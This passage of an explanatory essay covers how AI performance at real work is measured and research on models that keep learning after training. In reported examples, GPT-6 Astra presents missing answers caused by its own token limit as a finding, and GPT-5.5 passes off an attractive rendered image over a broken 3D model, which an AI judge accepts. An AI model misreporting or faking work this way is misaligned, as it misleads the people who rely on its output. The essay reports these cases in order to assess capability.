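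Weak judgement does little harm when testing an idea takes little compute. Chen Yueh-Han's agents could try many methods on small models and keep whichever scored best. Finding a replacement for the transformer this way is harder, because a new architecture or learning rule competes with one that thousands of engineers have tuned for years. It may do worse at small scale even if it would do better at large scale. For decades, neural networks did worse than rival methods on many tasks. Somebody has to decide which underperforming idea deserves a large and expensive trial, and at that point no score yet exists that could be used to train a model to make this decision well.

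## How AI performs in real work

In a May 2025 conversation with Patel, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made the strongest practical case for current methods. They argued that the algorithms of the time could automate most office work within about five years, even if nobody found better ones. Developers would collect enough examples and practice tasks for one kind of job, train a model on them, and move on to the next. The value of the work would pay for the data. This approach does not depend on models having good judgement or learning efficiently.

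A start-up called Mechanize announced in 2025 that it would build simulated workplaces for this purpose. Its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, puts US wages at about $18 trillion a year and names Douglas and Patel as investors. An occupation that earns a thousandth of that costs employers $18 billion a year. If $1 billion of training data could fully automate it, employers would save that much in wages in about three weeks.

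This plan needs no transfer of skill from one job to another, but somebody has to define each job's tasks and find a way to grade them. In June 2026, Patel described a more ambitious version as the main bet AI labs are now making. The bet is that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments should acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended problem despite mistakes and ambiguity. It could then do jobs that nobody had trained it for.

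If skills do not transfer from one task to another, models should improve quickly where labs have built practice tasks and slowly elsewhere. If they do transfer, performance should rise nearly everywhere.

### How to read a time horizon

The best-known measure of practical ability is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long the successful ones take. Models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

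*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If *b* is 1, the curve gives that model an 80% chance on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. The hours are human working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

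*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. METR published an update on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At the 3.6-month rate, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months.

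The figures for the newest models are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) notes that the test had few very long tasks, that the human times for these were often guesses, and that by early 2026 models had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. The November version of the test adds much longer tasks, but timing people on month-long projects is expensive. Automatic grading is also lenient. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm.

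METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week time horizon therefore applies to tasks like those used to measure it, not to all work that takes a person a week.

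### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its own staff gave to AI agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these estimates:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's test are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He accepts that METR timed people with general programming skill and that a specialist might be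 up to ten times faster, but this does not explain the whole gap.

The gap is smaller at 50% success. Fitting the curve above to OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about one-seventeenth of a working week, and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour. The 80% horizon is so short because success at OpenAI depends only weakly on task length. When a task takes twice as long, the success rate falls from 46% to 35%, so most failures must have a cause other than length.

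AI performance depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. Researchers also complained that apparently complete work could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening. This may be partly because staff give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. A four-hour task given to an agent in October may be harder than one from June, and the published figures are not enough to separate this effect from slower progress.

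### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a test of the same name that covers work well outside software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it consists of 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and a project counts as automated if human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement between them.

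When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase came from a better scaffold, which gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

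Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and about one project in six was acceptable. Each acceptable project therefore cost up to $950, well above the average professional's fee, even before counting the time someone would need to find the acceptable ones.

The failures can be hard to see. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Spotting the fake picture requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, which AI judges do as unreliably as AI workers.

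This is a serious problem for the plan to automate one job at a time, because reinforcement learning needs a grader. About two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects that this grader accepted would have been failures, so training against it would teach a model to produce convincing fakes. Human graders would be more reliable, but they take far longer than a program that runs a set of tests.

The index also shows that time horizons do not apply to every kind of work, because models' success rate does not fall on projects that take people longer. Models fail at some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

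Much of the work in these professions falls outside the test, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. Somebody has already talked to the client, agreed on what the client wants and collected the files.

A newer test called GDPx includes more of that work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In one task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company, and the model has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model passed 12% of the tasks when the test came out in early November, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and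 law.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which its employees know well enough to grade strictly. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his tasks to models, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI then built a larger test, and in the first round six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

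The second round appeared on November 17. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the grading criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor, in a task that involved analysing a data centre.

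Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give examples of failures from the first round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer drew a simple one. In the November round, models had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

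Surge AI, which sells training data, found a similar weakness in tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one example, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't warn her, as a good adviser would have, that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027.

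The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The average score is a better measure of progress. Claude Fable's rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, while the leading OpenAI model's stayed at 65%.

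An 82% score does not mean that a model can do 82% of the job, because one serious error can make an otherwise good report useless. Hong and colleagues also note that the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones, and that a manager would have sent back every piece of work for revision.

### Tasks that a model can repeat

Models learned programming and online shopping at different speeds, even though the results of both are easy to check. Patel attributes much of the difference to how easily a lab can repeat a task for practice.

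Repetition matters because RL learns by comparing attempts. If a model solves a programming problem once in 1,000 tries, a lab can run all 1,000 in parallel and soon have a success to reinforce. A court case may take years to produce one result. Nobody can run it again with a single argument changed, so it is hard to know which of the lawyer's decisions won the case. Learning in an environment that keeps changing and cannot be reset is a long-standing unsolved problem in RL.

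Patel admits that computer use also lagged for other reasons. Pretraining contains fewer good examples of people working with a screen than of text, and video quickly fills up a model's input. If the lack of practice sites is the main cause, progress should speed up once labs build realistic copies of common applications, and recent scores have risen:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
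|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 72.9% | – |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| RoboDojo (simulated two-armed robot) | 29.8% | 27.6% | 64.9% |

The figures come from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The Hindustan Times article also reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench. According to OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Models used to fail at most computer-use tasks, and they still get about a quarter of these wrong. The gains fit Patel's argument, because anyone can reset a test computer and try again. They would be evidence against it only if labs had not trained the models on copies of applications.

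OpenAI's internal results fit less well with the argument that AI does better at work that is easy to test and repeat. The company's agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure, even though software is easier to test and repeat than a good memo. However, the infrastructure tasks may be harder, and a mediocre memo may be more likely to count as a success than software with a bug.

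The robot scores are better evidence of transfer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the model as a tool for coding, finance and the sciences. Yet Hindustan Times reports that it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and that it also does well on robot tasks Anthropic never explicitly trained it on. But simulated robots are easy to reset, so the results show transfer to a new task, not yet to the kind of work that Patel thinks RL cannot reach.

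Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, tried something closer to that. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water systems local governments plan to build. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and also produced a marketing plan and prices. The model did far more than list suggestions, and nobody could have trained it on that particular business. But the test of the business is whether customers pay, which takes a year to find out and gives only one result.

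Patel's evidence against broad transfer is weak. Dario Amodei told him that models may do worse when users give them longer inputs than they had in training. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks do not fully carry over to long ones, but says he may be reading too much into it. METR's rising time horizons show that models now handle much longer tasks, but this could be because the skills carried over or because labs started training on longer tasks.

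### Cars and robots

AI has had more practice at driving than at almost any other physical task. By 2025, Waymo had published analyses covering more than 100 million driverless miles, and the company found that its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The cars have nevertheless handled some unusual situations badly. Several drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software to correct this. Its cars have also got in the way of emergency crews.

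Waymo's cars have a good safety record overall but still handle some rare situations badly, which is possible because nearly all of their miles are in ordinary traffic. A person who has never driven up to a fire crew at work still knows from life outside driving to keep out of its way. Waymo's difficulty supports the view that even extensive practice on one job leaves gaps that broader understanding would fill. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they were trained on a lot of text about fires and school buses.

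General-purpose robots are much further behind. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test by the company Artificial Analysis in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced new room layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models steered perfectly through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

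Grasping caused most of the trouble. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms and didn't use the fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though they knew it was fragile. Five practice runs are very few, so these results measure what a general model can do with little experience of a new body. A system trained for months on one robot might be able to load the dishwasher but fail at other tasks.

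### Missing tools, permissions and context

A model's low success rate at work may come from the software around it rather than from a lack of ability. Laurente-Ticong reports a test in which the group Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra's family of models stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. The model succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then changed the control software so that the model could adjust the speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to four minutes, and the cost per attempt dropped from $164 to $13.

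Restrictions on what a model may do have a similar effect. On GDPx, safety filters that block dangerous requests lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, according to Under30CEO. An agent also cannot finish most office jobs if it is not allowed to send emails or access company accounts. This caution can be sensible. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the consequences of errors largely explain where agents work well. An agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money, which is worse than the few minutes lost to reading a flawed research summary.

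Heavy use does not prove that a model is reliable. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, although those agents failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two hours or longer. An unreliable agent is still worth paying for where people can quickly spot and discard its bad attempts.

Economy-wide figures are even harder to interpret. Garicano's *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* notes that US unemployment was 4.1% in November 2026, only half a point higher than when ChatGPT appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of the year, or less than 0.1% of American workers. If AI could already do most office jobs cheaply, larger effects should eventually appear, but companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.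 Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

One way to find out what is missing is to keep the model fixed and change its surroundings, as Robocurve did. Another is to give a skilled person exactly the same files and controls. More access would not have prevented some of the failures described above. The tax agent had the date the client moved out, and GPT-6 Astra had information showing that its own token limit had cut off the answers. In both cases, a competent professional with the same information would have noticed the problem.

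The zeros in finance and law are harder to classify. The facts were in the files, but a junior lawyer also knows what such deals usually contain and where earlier ones went wrong. Employees learn much of this knowledge at work, and Patel notes that employers often say a new hire takes six months to become useful. A company can write some of it down for a model, but only the parts that someone realizes the model is missing.

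## Prototypes of models that keep learning after training

A deployed model can't learn this kind of unwritten knowledge on the job, because its weights are frozen and anything it works out during a session is lost when the session ends, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Companies now sell products that partly make up for this by storing notes, and researchers have built small models that learn by changing their own weights.

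### Why developers freeze the weights

Gradient descent still works after a model's release, so a developer could let the model train on every conversation. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback would be lost certification rather than the processor time required. A released model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests, all of which describe one set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes the same point about government safety tests, which examine a fixed version and stay valid until the next update. If the weights changed with every conversation, each conversation would make the existing test results out of date.

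Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that hostile users could easily teach racism to a model that keeps learning from its users, and that even well-meant feedback would probably make it lose its original training eventually.

### How new training overwrites old learning

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network's output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires 3 for the input (1, 0). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent on task A raises them equally until each is 1. When training continues on task B alone, gradient descent changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3, because the second has no effect on task B. The network's output is now correct for task B, but its output for task A has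 risen from 2 to 4.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if the training data mix examples from both. It doesn't find them when training on task B alone because, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, the new loss does nothing to preserve the old task. The network had enough capacity for both tasks, so a bigger network won't necessarily prevent forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

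*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that a model forgets more when an update changes it more. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by keeping updates small, but the model then learns less. In the paper's own experiments, models learned facts one after another. Sometimes a model no longer stated an earlier fact but still gave it a raised probability, so some forgotten knowledge may be recoverable.

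### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on long series of tasks. It is a separate problem from forgetting, which harms performance on tasks the network has already learned.

One cause is "dead" units. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training makes this happen for every input, the unit no longer affects the output, and gradient descent stops changing its weights. A new network starts with a varied supply of units with random weights, and this supply shrinks over many tasks.

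Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps ordinary gradient descent but constantly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to new random weights, which does little harm because those units were contributing little. The experiments used networks far smaller than a frontier language model. Labs already train one network in several long stages without it ceasing to learn, but a model that learned every day for years would go through many more stages.

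### The dispute over how much it matters

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever later agreed. In August Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

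Others think models can do without weight updates. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, considers continual learning a technical puzzle that distracts researchers, since larger systems with more context will end up indistinguishable from people who learn on the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly predicts that better notes and summaries will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Models already write summaries for themselves when their input fills up, so labs have a reason to train this skill anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that models without continual learning would still transform the economy.

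Patel answered this group in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's compute goes to running deployed models and does almost nothing to improve them, although a lab could learn from deployment what users need and which mistakes its models make. This overstates the waste somewhat, because labs do collect feedback for later training. Patel also contrasts a model's working memory, which keeps all its input in detail and grows with every token, with people, who compress their experience. He thinks compression helps people apply that experience to new cases. If he is right, a model should handle unfamiliar cases better after training on an experience than after reading a record of it.

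### Long inputs, notes, retrieval and retraining

Developers use four main substitutes for continual learning:

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | The exact content of the current session | Everything, once the session ends |
| Stored notes | Lessons that people can read, correct and delete | Details nobody wrote down, and skills that are hard to put into words |
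| Retrieval from documents | Exact facts and figures | Whatever the search fails to find |
| Periodic retraining | Skills the model can use without looking anything up | Speed, and most of what is particular to one user or company |

Several companies' models can take in one to two million tokens. Someone who listened to ordinary speech for 1,000 hours, about six months of work, would hear about nine million words, or 12 million tokens. That is about six times what the largest of these models can take in, without counting anything the person saw or did.

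In 2026, labs have developed stored notes more than any other substitute for updating a model's weights. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and rewrites its stored notes without changing the weights. The legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in tests with dreaming. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten used stored notes to cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. Neither figure comes with a starting rate, so Harvey's sixfold rise could be from 2% to 12% of tasks or from 15% to 90%.

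OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a similar system, which the company built because ChatGPT's stored memories became outdated or were wrong. Glasp reports that success on OpenAI's own test of factual recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 version to 82.8% in June 2026. The system can change a note that a user is going to Singapore in July to one that the user went. But users now see only a summary of what the system has stored, so they are less able to check and correct it.

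Notes have one clear advantage over weight updates because a different model can read them. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent found out whether it had completed a task correctly, wrote a short lesson and retrieved it for similar tasks. Other models could use these lessons too. A company that had taught a model its business through weight updates would probably have to repeat the training every time a better model came out.

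Qiu lists four ways this kind of support can fail. The information may be missing, a summary may distort it, the system may not select it, or the model may not use it. The tax agent that did not warn its client about the deadline had the information but did not use it, so better storage would not have helped.

Periodic retraining does change the weights. A lab collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, tests it and releases it. To limit forgetting, developers mix old training data with the new, as in the two-task example. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

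### Which kinds of change require new weights

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a group based mostly at UC Berkeley compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, while the tasks or the facts changed over time.

When the model had to learn three unrelated tasks in turn, a method that only rewrites the model's instructions learned fastest. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of this gain when the next task, biology, began. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It uses the model's previous version as a teacher, which keeps the new version close to what the model had already learned.

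The same caution became a weakness when facts changed. The researchers tested facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, along with facts that had stayed the same. Self-distillation roughly halved the model's score on unchanged facts, from 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. Rewriting the instructions gave the best score on changed facts, though only 0.24, and somewhat lowered the score on unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the score on changed facts without harming the score on unchanged ones. But it did badly on a third problem, predicting from company filings whether a share price would rise, because the rewards were mostly noise. Self-distillation was right about 62% of the time on that problem when tested on later years, compared with 50% for guessing.

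Notes worked better for office tasks. Agents had to complete chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Giving a 32-billion-weight model a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, every method almost always failed.

These results give Patel's compression argument some support, because instructions and playbooks did worst at predicting later share prices. But they come from small models that did not use long reasoning. A frontier model writes better notes and uses them better, so it may need weight updates less often.

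### Models that write their own training data

Simply training a model on a new document teaches it little. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found that models were much better at using a new fact to answer unfamiliar questions after seeing it in varied examples than after exact repetition. SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), has the model produce such examples itself.

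When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", which is material for its own fine-tuning. For instance, after reading a passage about a historical event, it might list the event's consequences. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on each self-edit and tests the copy. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind of self-edit that led to correct answers.

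Zweiger and colleagues tested this on simplified ARC puzzles with a model with one billion weights. SEAL succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% for self-edits without the reinforcement learning and 0% without any weight updates. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The method also needs a lot of compute, because every reward requires fine-tuning a copy of the model. With 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, one round of reinforcement learning needs 165 fine-tuned copies, which would be a serious expense with a frontier model.

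Synapse, a newer system from Georgia Tech, uses a second model to write the training material. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, with elections, disasters and sports results, so that no model could already know the answers. The second model wrote news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. After training on these, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% for a leading alternative. The lead was largest on questions that connected several events. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and searching a database worked better for those. Weights therefore seem better suited to storing relationships between facts than the facts themselves.

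### Memories that change at different speeds

Google's researchers have focused on the network's design. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a standard transformer as having memory at only two speeds. The attention mechanism takes in each new token immediately but keeps nothing after the session, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper adds intermediate speeds with a chain of blocks that update at different rates.

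Google's Hope architecture combines blocks that update at different rates with Titans, an earlier design in which a small memory module updates itself when it receives surprising input. Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Over a million tokens, the first changes 1,000 times and the last only ten. Each block adds up its errors over its own interval before it changes, so a single odd remark has little effect on the slowest block, but a recurring pattern can gradually alter it.

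Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, said the approach could mitigate "or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper itself is more cautious, describing forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to store new information.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, deal with the limit partly by adding capacity. While the model is "awake", it takes in information through its fast blocks. During a "sleep" phase it receives no input. It activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster block has learned. Then it "dreams", which here means that it writes practice material and fine-tunes itself on the most useful examples, as SEAL does. (Anthropic and OpenAI use the same word for rewriting notes.)

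In one experiment, models had to learn to translate two languages absent from their pretraining data, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on its input lost most of what it had gained, whereas Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Another experiment tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had learned but could no longer see:

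| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two levels of memory (transformer) | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, since removing it lowers the score by 10 to 13 points. The extra levels of memory add only one or two. For learning facts, at least, a fairly ordinary transformer that generates its own training material gets nearly all of the benefit. Even the best-scoring model gets more than half the questions wrong, although it was trained on the passages.

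### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights access and change them without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The three smaller models in the experiment either made no edit or damaged themselves. Continual learning is meant to accumulate gains, but these gains did not accumulate because every session started again from the original weights.

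Earlier that month, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Astra was repairing a known bug, and the models it edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. An edit that small would disturb little of what a model has already learned, so direct editing is attractive if it ever works on large models.

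### Whether 2026 brought a solution

Douglas's prediction has not come true for learning that changes a model's weights. By early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a general model that keeps updating its weights as it works, and their "dreaming" features change only stored text. Google publicised its sleep method on October 27, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes its use in a product as possible, not planned.

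The prediction looks better under a broader definition of continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, includes memory systems and libraries of stored skills alongside weight updates. Agents that use these memories and skills do improve from one session to the next, and customers find this valuable. Whether it is "satisfying" depends on the job. Notes are enough for remembering a file format or a client's preferences, but taste and judgement are harder to pass on through notes, as with Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI.

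The weight-based results also come from small models. SEAL's puzzle solver had one billion weights, Google's largest sleep experiments used eight billion, and the model that edited itself had 27 billion. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods, if they scale, may be closer to practical use than most people assume. A larger model would write better practice material for itself, but it might also forget more, and each update would take more computation to test. Nobody has published an experiment in which a frontier-sized model learns by updating its weights over months of real work.

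If SEAL or the transformer version of sleep scaled up, it would extend current methods, since both keep pretraining and gradient descent and add a new stage of training. Google calls Nested Learning a new paradigm, and Hope does change the architecture. But Behrouz and colleagues also present the chain of memory blocks as a generalisation of the transformer, with the transformer as the special case that has a single block. Christiano's test is whether a method depends on a new insight into intelligence, and by that test updating some layers more often than others looks fairly prosaic.

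### Oak Lab's case for starting over

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and co-author of the *Nature* paper, wants a more radical change. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from human text. In an October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

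The published algorithm addresses loss of plasticity, which is a different problem. The two are probably linked because the algorithm has to estimate how useful each unit is. A system with those estimates can reset useless units and could also protect useful ones from change. Such protection would not have saved the two-weight network, because the same weight mattered to both tasks and had to take a new value. That network needed a reminder of task A while it learned task B. A solution for large models would have to supply such reminders or store different skills in separate units, and either becomes harder as the number of skills grows.

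Sutton and Javed also argue that learning can never stop, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so any fixed set of weights is an approximation that will need correcting. This is a good argument against relying on one round of training, but notes and periodic retraining also supply corrections, though more slowly and less completely. Sutton and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. SEAL, Synapse and Google's sleep method all depend on synthetic data, but they use it mainly to restate real information or an experimenter's invented facts, not to replace the world with a simulation.

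Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. An agent that met this target without pretraining on human text would be a new paradigm by almost any definition. It would also have to learn from far fewer examples than current models need, because it would experience each event only once.

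## Prototypes that learn from the physical world and from trial and error

Oak Lab is one of several new companies whose founders want AI to depend less on human text. Transformer divides the alternatives into two approaches that people can pursue separately. One is to build world models, which use video and other sensor data to learn how situations change. The other is to make RL an agent's main source of knowledge, whereas today's labs apply it to models that have already learned most of what they know from text.

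### LeCun's case against predicting text and pixels

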